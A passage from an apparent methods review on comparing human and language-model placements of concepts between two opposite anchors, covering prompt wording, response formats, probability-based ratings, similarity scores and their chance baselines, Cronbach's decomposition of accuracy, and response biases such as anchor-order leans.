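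Human and model ratings can also run in opposite directions. Kriegmair and Wulff gave their models the arousal scale in its original wording, but the publishers of the human norms had since reversed the numbers. The researchers had to subtract each model rating from 10 before comparing the two sets. Without this step, a model that agreed with people would have appeared to disagree.

Scales with incoherent anchors can be useful as a control. A respondent who must place "beach" on a scale from "teapot" to "Thursday" will give a number, so a complete set of answers is no evidence that a scale makes sense. If a person and a model match as closely on nonsense pairs as on "stressful" and "thrilling", the match probably comes from a shared habit, such as choosing the middle. Some of Huynh's models responded reliably to each item and still did no better than random choice, which is another reason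 to include this baseline.

### Four questions about one cue

"Where does bungee jumping go between stressful and thrilling?" can be at least four different questions. Imagine a woman who is terrified of heights and whose friends are fairly cautious. Her answers might look like this:

| Instruction | Her answer | What it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Where do you place it? | 0.10 | Her own dread |
| Where would most people place it? | 0.70 | Her beliefs about the public |
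| Where would someone like you place it? | 0.25 | Her idea of her own group, probably coloured by her own feelings |
| Your teammate gave this clue. Where is the target? | 0.95 | Her guess about why the teammate chose it |

The last answer is the highest because a teammate with a target of 0.70 could have said "roller coaster". Choosing "bungee jumping" instead suggests a target near the end of the scale.

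Only the first instruction asks for her evaluative stance, and even then she could take it as a question about what bungee jumping is like in general. "How would you feel about doing it?" is clearer. Her answers to the other three could be the same as those of someone who loves heights.

The TUX study used a version of the third instruction, asking people to answer as their "other self" would. The woman might take this literally and answer 0.10, or think of her friends and answer 0.25. Li and colleagues intended the framing to encourage careful thought, and they suggest running a control group without it. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much the framing changed people's answers.

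People and models may also be answering different questions even when the wording is the same. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) gave models the instructions that human raters had received, adding only a request to answer with a number. For one rating, people had to use their own judgement about how much they experience a concept by tasting. A model has never tasted anything and can answer only from what people have written about taste. Asking a model without a profile where it places a concept may therefore amount to asking where most people would place it.

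*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) recommends stating in the prompt whose perspective the model should take. If a prompt simply asks for a word's familiarity from 1 to 7, the model may not interpret "familiarity" as the researcher does, and it isn't told whether to rate as an adult native speaker, a child or someone learning the language. The guide also suggests giving examples of words that should score 1 and 7. This makes sense when producing norms, because the aim is to predict human ratings as well as possible. In a test of agreement, the examples would show the model some of the judgements being tested, unless the researcher takes them from a different scale. Naming a perspective can also lead a model to exaggerate group differences, as seemed to happen with users and non-users of Straattaal.

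### Guessing what a clue-giver meant

Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, used the fourth kind of instruction in Attuned, a game modelled on *Wavelength*. Two teams play, each made up of two copies of the same model. One copy, the sender, writes a clue for a hidden target, as the Psychic does, but both its teammate and the opposing team guess where the target is. The sender's goal is for its teammate to guess closer than the opponents, so the best clue is one that only the teammate understands. Each team has ten short stories that the other team does not, which makes such clues possible.

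Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the 91 spectrums in response to a prompt for scales on which people would debate the placements. They include "a place you'd visit" to "a place you'd live", and "comedy" to "tragedy". These scales would suit a test of stance quite well, but under the instructions, a model that guesses 80 is estimating what the sender had in mind and need not have its own view of the clue.

Six models played 105 games. In 29 to 37 per cent of rounds, depending on the model, the sender's teammate guessed closer than the opponents and near enough to the target to score. Ahuja and colleagues regard this as a possible sign that models are poor at working out what others will think, and report that senders mostly misjudged how their teammate would read the clue. The success rate is hard to judge because a clear clue helps both teams and the researchers give no figure for chance.

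The result is still informative about the instructions. Two copies of one model should place most cues similarly when asked separately, so they would do very well on a test of independent placement. Yet this did not enable them to communicate privately. A score in a game like this, whether low or high, is therefore poor evidence of whether two parties evaluate things alike.

### Sliders, numbers and choices

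A slider records small differences. In the TUX study, people dragged a marker along a line from −100 to 100, while the agents wrote a number from 0 to 100. The researchers rescaled both to run from 0 to 1, so 60 on the human slider became (60 + 100)/200 = 0.80. But people use sliders differently, and one person's 0.80 may express the same enthusiasm as another's 0.95. Writing a number is also not quite the same task as dragging a marker.

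A short scale, such as 1 to 7, is quick to use and makes results easy to compare with existing norms, most of which use short scales. It also loses information, because two people who would choose 0.80 and 0.86 on a slider may have to pick the same step.

The range of numbers can affect agreement. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026; a different group from the TUX researchers) had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on three ranges. They compared the students' average scores with the models' using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when both give identical scores and, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if one side always scores higher. Agreement was highest on the range from 0 to 5 (0.853), followed by 0 to 100 (0.840) and 0 to 10 (0.805). The students and models could use fractions on all three ranges, so the number of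 available steps does not explain the difference.

That makes 0 to 5 a reasonable default, but the best range varied by task. It was 0 to 100 for judging how similar two sentences are, and 0 to 10 for judging the quality of answers to open questions. Agreement also differed far more between tasks than between ranges. On the 0 to 5 range, it was 0.891 for moral choices and 0.517 for the open questions. There were only 25 items per task, and no task involved placing a concept between two opposites.

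Other formats avoid numbers. In a best–worst choice, the respondent sees, say, four activities and picks the most thrilling and the least thrilling. If A is the most thrilling and D the least, this settles five of the six pairwise comparisons, all except B against C. A habit of choosing high numbers cannot affect the result. But the format gives only an order, so it cannot show whether a person finds bungee jumping thrilling at all. Someone who would love all four activities and someone who would hate them all can make the same choices.

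Triplets also remove the scale. The respondent either picks the odd one out of three concepts or says which of two is closer to the third. Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) used the second version in *CAT, RAT, MEOW* because raters can differ in how they use a numerical scale. They compared models with the majority choice of at least 17 people on each of 2,539 triplets. The average person agreed with the majority 82 per cent of the time, and the best models did about as well.

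The triplet format gives researchers less control over the kind of similarity being judged. Asked whether "rat" or "meow" is closer to "cat", most people chose "meow", but "rat" was closer in the hidden states of every model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Both answers are reasonable, since rats and cats are both animals and cats meow. Researchers can regain some control by naming an evaluation in the question, for instance by asking which of two activities is closer to a third in pleasantness. The number of triplets also grows quickly, from 9,880 for 40 concepts to 161,700 for 100.

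Researchers also need to present choices to a model carefully. Huynh found that small models ignored what the options meant when they answered with a letter, as in a multiple-choice exam. In 11 of 32 conditions, they chose the same letter every time. Huynh therefore scored the wording of each option instead of its letter in the main analyses.

### Getting a rating out of a model

Taking one reply per item requires the least computation and resembles how researchers collect human data, since a person normally answers each item once. But if the model would give 0.6 on one occasion and 0.9 on another, a single reply may match a person's answer by luck.

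Averaging many replies reduces this problem, because the typical error of the average is the standard deviation of the replies divided by the square root of their number. If a model's replies on a scale from 1 to 7 have a standard deviation of 3, which is about the maximum possible, the typical error is about 1.3 points with five replies and about 0.5 with 32. Most models vary much less than this on most words, so a few replies are often enough.

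With access to the probabilities of the next token, a researcher can calculate the average directly by multiplying each possible rating by its probability and adding up the results:

expected rating = Σ k × p(k)

*Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo, when asked to rate the metaphor "Evolution is a lottery", gave a probability of 0.768 to the answer 2, 0.195 to 3 and 0.037 to 1. The expected rating is 2 × 0.768 + 3 × 0.195 + 1 × 0.037 = 2.158. Taking only the most likely answer would give 2, which doesn't reflect that 3 was more probable than 1.

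The expected rating can mislead when a model splits its probability between the extremes of the scale. If it gives a probability of one half to 1 and one half to 7, the expected rating is 4, an answer the model would never give. A person who chose 4 would then appear to agree with it perfectly. It therefore helps to look at all the probabilities before reducing them to one number.

*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) describes several ways to misread the probabilities. The same answer can exist as two tokens, with and without a space in front, so the researcher has to add their probabilities. This can change which answer ranks first. An option with two versions at 0.25 each beats an option with a single version at 0.40, although a model that always writes its most likely token would write the latter. On longer scales, the probability of "1"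 includes the cases where the model goes on to write "12". If the valid answers together have a low probability, the model was probably about to write something else, such as a refusal.

Options of several words are harder still. "Moves" is one token in the models that Huynh tested, while "stays still" is three, and the product of three probabilities is usually smaller than a single probability. Huynh compared three scoring rules, including one that averages over the tokens and one that corrects for how likely the model is to choose each option when given no item. In two comparisons, the rules gave the same option only 58.0 and 63.4 per cent of the time. A placement that depends this much on the scoring rule can hardly count as the model's view.

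The models' probabilities also don't show how people's opinions vary. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) asked people and models to judge many statements. People split almost evenly on plenty of them, but most models put nearly all the probability on either yes or no.

The model can also be asked to reason in writing before it answers. In *On the Same Wavelength?*, this generally made the guesses more accurate and brought their spread closer to that of people's guesses. But that task had a correct target. Where there is none, reasoning may just bring in trained values, a possibility that Apsel and Jones raised. The prompt in the TUX study gave conflicting instructions, first asking the agents for their reasons and then telling them to use their intuition and not overthink it.

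Whichever method a researcher uses, asking the question may change what it is supposed to measure. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) studied eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and found directions in their hidden states for four mood scales, such as sad to happy. Asking a model to rate its mood moved its position along these directions by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with its position when the conversation continued without the question. A question about the length of its last reply had just as large an effect. The ratings were only weakly related to the model's position before the question and more closely related to its position afterwards. The study concerns reports about the model itself, and placing a beach on a scale may work differently. Still, it suggests that the act of asking partly shapes a model's rating, and that a researcher should try more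 than one wording before calling the rating a lasting tendency.

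## What a similarity score rewards

When a person and a model have placed the same cues, a researcher still has to turn two lists of numbers into one measure of agreement. The obvious method is to take the gap between the two placements of each cue, average the gaps and subtract the result from one. TUX works this way. For k cues, with the person's placements h₁ to hₖ and the agent's placements a₁ to aₖ, Li and colleagues compute

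TUX = 1 − (|h₁ − a₁| + |h₂ − a₂| + … + |hₖ − aₖ|) / k

Identical answers score 1. A score of 0 is possible only if the two parties choose opposite ends of every spectrum.

### Distance and correlation

In the following made-up example, a person places three cues at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and four models place the same cues.

| Model | Placements | Distance score | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
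| Same order, shifted up | 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Always the middle | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.80 | undefined |
| Same order, squeezed together | 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Reverse order | 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.60 | −1 |

The shifted model orders the cues exactly as the person does, but its answers are all 0.2 too high. The model that always answers 0.5 gets the same distance score, although it does not distinguish between the cues. Even the model that reverses the person's order scores 0.60, which could be mistaken for moderate agreement.

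Correlation separates these cases, but it ignores the shift, and a gap of 0.2 could be the difference between someone who would try bungee jumping and someone who would not. It also depends on which anchor is on the left. Swapping the anchors of the third cue turns the person's 0.8 into 0.2 and the shifted model's 1.0 into 0. The underlying judgements have not changed and the distance score is still 0.80, but the correlation drops from 1 to 0.82. This does not matter if every cue is on the same scale, such as unpleasant to pleasant, but it is a serious weakness in a test like TUX, where each cue has its own anchors in an arbitrary order.

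The choice of measure matters with real data too. *A Comparison of Measures for Assessing Profile Similarity in Dyads* (Carlier, Karch and colleagues, 2024) applied 43 similarity measures to five sets of emotion ratings and grouped the measures that gave similar results. Measures based on differences formed a stable group. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation gave results like one kind of measure in some data sets and like another kind in others, so the paper advises against it and suggests Spearman's correlation, which uses only the order of the ratings. Spearman's correlation would not help with arbitrary anchors, because swapping them changes the order as well.

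### What chance and a fixed answer earn

A distance score looks like a percentage of agreement, but answers that have nothing to do with the person can still score well above zero. Take a person who is equally likely to choose any position on the scale, and a model that answers x. A share x of the person's answers are to the left of the model's, at an average distance of x/2. The rest, a share 1 − x, are to the right, at an average distance of (1 − x)/2. The average distance is therefore

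(x² + (1 − x)²) / 2

If human answers are uniformly random from 0 to 1, a model that answers x is on average (x² + (1 − x)²)/2 away from them, and its score is 1 minus that distance. The average distance is 0.25 for a model that always answers 0.5 and 0.5 for one that always chooses the same end, so they score 0.75 and 0.50. If the model also answers uniformly at random, x² and (1 − x)² both average 1/3, so the average distance is 1/3 and the score is about 0.667.

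These baselines assume that the person uses the whole scale evenly. If two people answer at random between 0.4 and 0.6, their similarity score is about 0.93. If a person chooses 0 and 1 equally often, any unrelated answer scores 0.50 on average. A researcher therefore has to calculate the baseline from people's actual answers. The average TUX scores for the main model, about 0.65 to 0.67, are close to the figure for random answers, but that alone does not show that the agents were answering at random.

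Luck also has a large effect on a short test. For two people answering at random, the gap on one cue has a standard deviation of about 0.24, which falls to about 0.10 for the average of six cues. About one in six such pairs would score above 0.76. A high score for one person and one agent on six cues is therefore weak evidence of alignment.

The same formula gives lower scores to people who give extreme answers. Someone who places a cue at 0.5 scores 0.75 on average with a model that answers at random, whereas someone who places it at 0 or 1 scores 0.50. Li and colleagues seem to have found this effect. People who were more confident in their placements had lower TUX scores, and confidence was the strongest predictor in the main analysis. Follow-up checks suggested that confident people gave more extreme or unusual answers. These results therefore don't show that the agents understood hesitant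 people better.

### Why hedging pays

Suppose a third of people place a cue at 0.2, a third at 0.5 and a third at 0.8. One model reproduces this split by giving each answer a third of the time. Of the nine equally likely pairings of a person's answer with the model's, three match, four are 0.3 apart and two are 0.6 apart. The average distance is (4 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.6)/9 = 0.267, so the model scores 0.733. Another model always answers 0.5. It is 0.3 away from two-thirds of the people and matches the rest, so it scores 0.80.

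The model that has learned how opinion varies scores lower than the constant model, which ignores the variation. A second person drawn from the same population would also average 0.733, so the constant model would appear to agree with people better than they agree with each other.

This happens because the median, the answer with half the people on each side, minimises the average absolute distance. If the constant model moved from 0.5 to 0.6, it would be 0.1 closer to the people at 0.8 but 0.1 further from the other two groups. Moving reduces the average distance only when more people are ahead than behind, which is not the case at the median. Varying the answer doesn't help either, because the model's expected score is then the average of the scores its separate answers would get, and none of them scores higher than the median.

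The median can be far from the middle of the scale. If 60 per cent of people place a cue at 0.9 and 40 per cent at 0.1, a model that always answers 0.9 scores 0.68. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.60, and reproducing the split scores 0.616. The model therefore scores highest by always siding with the majority, even though its score against each person in the minority is only 0.20.

Squaring the distances does not solve the problem. The best fixed answer becomes the mean instead of the median, but in the three-way split the constant model still has a lower average squared distance (0.06) than the model that reproduces the split (0.12).

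A score can avoid rewarding this if it gives credit for the model's own variation. A researcher asks the model many times, takes the average distance between its answers and the person's, and subtracts half the average distance between pairs of the model's own answers:

E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the person's placement, and X and X′ are two separate model answers. Lower scores are better. The model that reproduces the split gets 0.267 − 0.133 = 0.133, and the constant model gets 0.20 − 0 = 0.20, so the two are now ranked correctly. This is the continuous ranked probability score. Its average over a population is lowest when the model's answers have the same distribution as people's answers.

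That is suitable for testing whether a model knows the range of opinion. A simpler way to test whether it knows individuals is to take one cue at a time and correlate the model's answers for many different people with those people's own answers. If the model gives everyone the same answer, no correlation can be computed. Squeezing the answers towards the middle doesn't change the correlation, and neither does swapping the anchors, because this reverses both sets of answers.

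### Cronbach's objection to a single score

Psychologists ran into these problems in the early 1950s, when they often measured empathy by asking one person to predict another's answers to a questionnaire and scoring how close the predictions were. Cronbach (1954) objected that such a score combines several abilities and habits, some of which have little to do with understanding other people. His technical report, *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, became a well-known journal article in 1955.

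Cronbach used squared distances because they separate neatly into parts. The following made-up example applies the method to a model that predicts how two people will place two cues.

| | Bungee jumping | A large party | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's placement | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Tom's placement | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Average placement | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Model's prediction for either person | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

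The four errors are 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0, so the average squared error is (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0)/4 = 0.06. Cronbach divides this average into four components. All four measure error, including the two with "accuracy" in their names, so smaller is better.

- Elevation is the error in the overall average. The model's average is 0.6 and the people's is 0.5, which contributes 0.1² = 0.01.
- Differential elevation is the error in predicting whose answers are higher overall. Ana's average is 0.1 above the mean and Tom's 0.1 below it, but the model predicts no difference, which contributes another 0.01.
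- Stereotype accuracy is the error in predicting how the cues differ for people in general. The model correctly puts bungee jumping 0.2 above the party, so this component is 0.
- Differential accuracy is the error that remains for a particular person on a particular cue. Ana rates bungee jumping 0.2 higher than her own average and the cue's average would suggest, and Tom rates it 0.2 lower. The model misses this, and the pattern for the party is the reverse, so the component is 0.2² = 0.04.

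The components add up to 0.06. The same predictions score 0.80 when measured by absolute distance, even though the model doesn't distinguish Ana from Tom. That score comes entirely from predicting roughly how people answer and how the cues compare.

Cronbach used this to question earlier findings. Kalma Chowdhry and Theodore Newcomb had reported that group leaders were better than other members at estimating what percentage of the group held each of many opinions. Their score combined elevation with stereotype accuracy, so the leaders might have scored higher only because they used a more suitable range of percentages.

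Cronbach also worked out how strongly a judge should distinguish between people. If the judge's averages are right, the average squared error on one item is

σ_y² + σ_x² − 2rσ_xσ_y

where σ_x is the spread of people's real answers, σ_y is the spread of the judge's predictions and r is the correlation between the two. Let σ_x be 1 and r be 0.4. A judge who gives everyone the average answer has an error of 1. A judge who makes people differ as much as they really do has an error of 1 + 1 − 0.8 = 1.2, which is worse, even though the judge knows something about them. The best spread is r times the real one. With a spread of 0.4, the error is 0.16 + 1 − 0.32 = 0.84.

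So treating people as individuals improves a judge's score only if the judge does it cautiously. Cronbach cites a finding by the educational psychologist N. L. Gage that judges predicted a stranger's answers better when they described the typical member of the stranger's group than when they tried to describe the stranger. Similarly, adding a description of someone's background to a profile-conditioned agent could lower its score, even if the description is informative, if the model exaggerates its importance.

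To illustrate the method, Cronbach analysed data from eight applicants for interviewing jobs at Cornell University, who interviewed one another and then predicted each other's answers to eight questions. One applicant predicted the pattern of average answers very well, with a correlation of 0.92, but scored poorly on stereotype accuracy because the predicted averages had a spread of 0.76 when the real spread was 0.44. The formula gives a squared error about five times what it would have been if the applicant had predicted the same pattern with suitably smaller differences.

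The Cornell data also show that a score can be reliable without measuring a reliable skill. Differential accuracy was fairly consistent across questions, with a reliability of 0.73, but the judges' skill at identifying who would give the higher answers had a reliability of only 0.18. Each judge was consistent in how much their predictions varied from person to person (0.79). Judges who exaggerated the differences between people did so on every question and were consistently wrong. Eight people are too few for firm conclusions, as Cronbach says, but the same thing could easily happen with models, since some use much more of a scale than others.

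### Typical and person-specific agreement

Psychologists call a person's list of scores a profile. In 1953, Cronbach and Goldine Gleser distinguished three ways two profiles can be alike: elevation (their averages), scatter (how much the scores vary) and shape (which scores are high and which are low). Carlier and colleagues note that a distance score is sensitive to all three. Two profiles can be alike in all three simply because both are typical.

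Later researchers therefore compared each profile with the average one. Furr (2008) argues in *A Framework for Profile Similarity* that researchers have to consider similarity together with normativeness and distinctiveness. *A More Complete Picture of Personality* divides a profile into the sample's average scores (the normative component) and the individual's deviations from them (the distinctive component). Typical agreement is a match on the normative component, and person-specific agreement is a match on the distinctive one.

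A small example shows how different the two can be.

| | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Cue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human placement | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| One person's placement | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Model's placement | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The person's and the model's judgements have a correlation of 0.91 and a distance score of 0.87. The person deviates from the average by +0.05, −0.10 and +0.05, and the model by −0.05, +0.10 and −0.05, so their deviations have a correlation of −1. Both follow the general pattern of which cues people place high and low, but wherever this person differs from the average, the model differs in the opposite direction.

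Carlier and colleagues recommend subtracting averages when a common pattern shapes everyone's ratings. In their data, people rated positive emotions higher than negative ones, so the raw correlations were high for nearly every pair. However, subtracting the human average n from both parties' ratings does not change a distance score, because the gap between h − n and a − n equals the gap between h and a. The distance in the example remains 0.133.

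Centring people's answers on the human average and the agents' answers on the agents' average does change the distance. Carlier and colleagues did something similar with couples, centring men's and women's ratings separately. In a test of people and models, this would also remove any difference between the average person and the average agent, which the researcher may want to measure.

Another option is to multiply the two deviations on each cue and add up the products. The sum is positive when the person and the model tend to be unusual in the same direction. Dividing it by the product of the two deviation vectors' lengths gives a cosine between −1 and 1. Unlike a correlation, the cosine stays the same when a cue's anchors are swapped, because both deviations change sign and their product does not change.

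These products are already hidden inside a squared distance. On one cue, let p be the person's deviation from the human average and q the agent's. The squared gap is

(p − q)² = p² + q² − 2pq

The first term is large if the person is unusual, whichever agent they are compared with, and the second is large if the agent is unusual. Only the last term depends on whether the two are unusual in the same way. If most people and agents stay close to the average, differences in how unusual they are can easily outweigh the last term.

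### The four parts of a pair's score

When many people have been compared with many agents, a researcher can separate these influences without looking at individual cues. The method comes from research on how people see one another. Kenny (2020), in *The Atomic Structure of Interpersonal Perception*, explains it with a fan called Dave who rates Beyoncé's talent. The rating depends on how talented Dave thinks singers are in general, how talented fans in general think Beyoncé is, and how Dave regards Beyoncé in particular, all relative to the average rating. The same arithmetic works for similarity scores:

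score = overall mean + person effect + agent effect + pair effect

The person effect is how far someone's average score with all the agents is above or below the overall mean. The agent effect is the same difference for an agent's average score with all the people. The pair effect is what remains of a pair's score after subtracting the overall mean and the other two effects.

Suppose that agent A has Ana's background, agent T has Tom's, and a longer test gives these scores:

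| | Agent A | Agent T | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Tom | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Ana's person effect is 0.78 − 0.70 = 0.08, and agent A's effect is 0.74 − 0.70 = 0.04. Added to 0.70, these two effects alone would give the pair a score of 0.82. Their actual score is 0.84, so their pair effect is 0.02. Tom's person effect is −0.08 and agent T's effect is −0.04, which would give them a score of 0.58. Their actual score is 0.60, so their pair effect is also 0.02.

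The raw scores are misleading here. Ana and her agent score higher than Tom and his, mostly because Ana is easy to match and her agent matches people well in general. Tom's score with his own agent is the lowest in the table, and he scores higher with Ana's agent. After accounting for how easy each person is to match and how well each agent matches people in general, both agents match their own person better than expected, by exactly the same amount.

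A person effect can have several causes, and two of them don't require any agent to have information about the person. Cronbach pointed out that anyone who uses a scale in the typical way is easier to predict, even for a judge who has never met them. And if the agents all lean in one direction, people who lean the same way will tend to score well with all of them.

The pair effect includes luck as well as any special match. An effect of 0.02 is much smaller than the chance variation in one six-cue score, so it can be detected only by averaging over many pairs or by seeing the same pair repeat it on new cues. In the TUX study, Li and colleagues predicted scores from the traits of the people and the agents, which explained about 18 per cent of the variation. Adding terms for how the two combined on each trait explained only about another 0.3 per cent of the variation. These terms can miss a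 special match that does not depend on those traits, but they are the most likely to detect agreement between similar personalities.

### What a score has to beat

Whether a gap between two people is small depends on how much random pairs differ. *An exploratory study of perceived and actual similarity* compared 30 pairs of friends with 30 random pairs, all of them young Japanese women. In extraversion, friends and random pairs both differed by 0.18 on average. On attitudes to breaking the law, friends differed by 0.10 and random pairs by 0.21. Friends were therefore more alike than random pairs in their moral attitudes, but not in extraversion.

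A person-to-model score needs several comparisons, because each rules out a different explanation. Random answers are the easiest to beat. When people's answers are split evenly among 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, a model that answers at random over the whole scale scores 0.69 on average. A constant answer is harder to beat, scoring 0.80 in the same example. A model that scores no higher than the constant answer may have gained nothing from the cues.

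The average human answer to each cue is even harder to beat on most tests, because it varies with the cue. For a distance score, the researcher should use the median and exclude the person being tested, so that their own answer does not influence the benchmark. If a model beats this benchmark for a particular person by a margin too large and consistent to be luck, it has some information about that person beyond how people typically answer.

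Comparing the person with another human shows how well two members of the population normally match. This helps in interpreting a score, but it is not an upper limit, because in the three-way split another human scores 0.733 and even the constant model scores higher. A better guide to the upper limit is how closely the person's answers match their original ones when they retake the test.

The remaining comparison is with the same model given no profile. If the model scores as well without the profile, the profile has not improved the match. A lower score with the profile is ambiguous for the reason Cronbach identified, since the model may have learned something about the person but exaggerated it.

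Li and colleagues use a different baseline, which they call random. It is a person's average score over all the agents' attempts, and they compare it with the score for the agent whose traits are closest to the person's. They do not report scores for a constant answer, the average human answer, another human or a model without a profile. Their comparison removes the person effect, because both scores are for the same person, but it does not necessarily remove the agent effect. If the agents closest to most people also give the most typical answers, they will score higher than the average agent whoever they are compared with. Shuffling the matches, so that each person is compared with an agent chosen for somebody else, would keep the same agents in the comparison and remove this advantage.

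### Reasons to keep the simple score

A distance score has several advantages. It is easy to understand, as in "They were 20 points apart on average." *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being*, which compares partners' ways of managing emotions, notes that difference scores reflect how people commonly think about their differences. The score also works for a single pair, without a large sample to estimate averages from. It gives a result even if one party puts every cue in the same place, and the order of the anchors doesn't affect it.

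It also keeps information about level, which other measures discard. If a user rates every item on a list of risky activities as mildly unpleasant and a model rates them all as thrilling, the two may still rank them in the same order. For an assistant that plans holidays, the difference in level probably matters more than the order.

Reliability is a more serious concern. *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being* also warns that difference scores can be unreliable when the two ratings are positively correlated, because subtraction removes what the ratings share but leaves the noise in both. If both ratings have a reliability of 0.8 and the same spread, and they correlate at 0.6, the reliability of the signed difference is (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. Absolute distances have a similar problem, though the exact figure will differ. The more closely a model's answers follow people's,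 the more of the remaining gap is likely to be noise.

Researchers can keep the distance measure and account for typical answers separately. *Similarity and Positivity of Personality Profiles Consistently Predict Relationship Satisfaction in Dyads* does this for couples, where partners who describe themselves positively tend to look similar and also to be satisfied. Instead of subtracting the average profile, which is the usual remedy, the study includes both the distance between profiles and their positivity when predicting satisfaction. A study of people and models could likewise report the distance along with how far each party is from the average human answer. A pair that is close together but far from the average is a much better candidate for person-specific agreement than a pair that is also close to the average, which agrees in a typical way.

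## Separating an evaluation from a habit of answering

A person and a model may both place "bungee jumping" at 0.80 because both tend to answer towards the right of the scale, whatever the cue. Psychologists call this habit a response bias. A similarity score counts the match as agreement. Subtracting the average human answer does not fully correct for this, because each respondent's own habit remains in the remainder.

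### Habits of people and models

*What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* describes three habits in people: choosing the ends of a scale, choosing the middle, and agreeing with statements regardless of their content. The strength of these habits differs from person to person, stays stable over time and carries over from one trait to another. Response biases and evaluative stances are both stable, so stability cannot be used to tell them apart.

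The response format can also create habits of answering. *On the round number bias and wisdom of crowds* reports experiments in which people who typed their estimates favoured round numbers, while people who marked a scale did not. In the TUX study only the agents wrote numbers, so if they also favour round numbers, part of the gap between a person and an agent comes from the format.

Models can also prefer particular numbers. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) measured this by asking five small open models for random integers and recording how far the probabilities were from an even spread. It then used these preferences to correct the models' scores in rating tasks. When the models judged how similar two sentences were, the better version of the correction raised the average rank correlation with human scores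 from 0.62 to 0.72. Most of the gain came from Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47, so a number preference had been hiding much of its judgement. When the models judged how helpful a reply was, the same correction hardly changed the average correlation (0.130 to 0.138).

The numbers on the scale also affect a model's ratings. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models rate texts on 16 versions of a scale. They compared versions that differed only in whether the model could use fractions, how many points the scale had, or whether its numbers went below zero. One change of this kind moved the rescaled rating by about 0.10 on average and put about a fifth of the texts into a different third of the scale. Only 8 to 10 per cent of texts changed thirds when rated for sentiment, which runs between two opposites, compared with 29 to 40 per cent for toxicity,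 which runs from none to a lot. Detailed scoring criteria in the prompt made almost no difference.

People also react to such changes. Jo and colleagues cite a survey experiment in which respondents chose the lower half of a scale less often when it was numbered from −5 to 5 than when it was numbered from 0 to 10. In the TUX study, only the human slider had negative numbers. If people could see them, that difference alone may have shifted some placements.

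A third habit is favouring an option because of its position in the list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six open models grade texts on a five-point scale and rotated the order in which the prompt listed the grades. A model with no preference for any position would choose each one 20 per cent of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last grade in the list 31.4 per cent of the time and the first 11.5 per cent. GPT-OSS 20B showed the opposite pattern, choosing the last 16.8 per cent of the time and the first 27.8 per cent, while GPT-OSS 120B was close to even. Averaging grades over different orders brought the strongly biased models closer to human ratings. Where averaging helped, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave.

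### Reversing the anchors

A researcher can detect a tendency to favour one side by asking for each placement twice, with the anchors swapped the second time. In this made-up example, a person and two models place "bungee jumping".

| Respondent | Stressful (0) to thrilling (1) | Thrilling (0) to stressful (1) | Judgement | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
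| Model B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

If f is the first placement and r the second, then

judgement = (f + 1 − r) / 2

lean = (f + r − 1) / 2

Both models match the person exactly in the first order. Model B differs from the person by 0.60 in the second, because it answers 0.80 whichever anchor is on the right. Its corrected judgement is 0.50, so its answers contain no information about whether bungee jumping is stressful or thrilling. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) applies the same idea to moral statements by averaging a model's answers on a scale from 1 to 7 and on the inverted scale.

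The calculation does not identify the cause of a lean. Model B might favor high numbers or the anchor that the prompt names last. Naming the right-hand anchor first, without changing the numbers, would separate the two. The calculation also misses habits that treat both sides alike. A respondent who always answers 0.5 has a lean of 0, and so does one who moves every answer to the nearest end of the scale. A respondent whose answers are noisy must be asked several times in each order, or chance will look like a lean.

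Reversing the order of response options usually has a small effect on people's answers. *Effects of Response Option Order on Likert-Type Psychometric Properties and Reactions* lists ten earlier studies. The averages differed by 0.04 to 0.18 standard deviations in nine of them and by 0.66 in the tenth.

The results for models vary much more. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), flipping the response scale moved a small model's average answers by about a fifth of the scale, always in favour of later options. In *Stance Drift* (2026), reversing the answer choices changed a summary measure only from 0.570 to 0.584, although a summary can stay the same while individual answers move. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) reversed a scale from 1 to 5 that measured whether models weigh evidence properly or present both sides as equal. OpenAI's models averaged 1.32 on the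 original and 4.51 on the reverse, and Meta's averaged 1.67 and 4.12. Without any lean towards one end of the scale, each company's two averages would add up to 6. They add up to 5.83 for OpenAI and 5.79 for Meta, a lean of only about a tenth of a point per average, and OpenAI stayed ahead of Meta in both directions. This check is rough because the reversed version used new questions.

### Reversing the question

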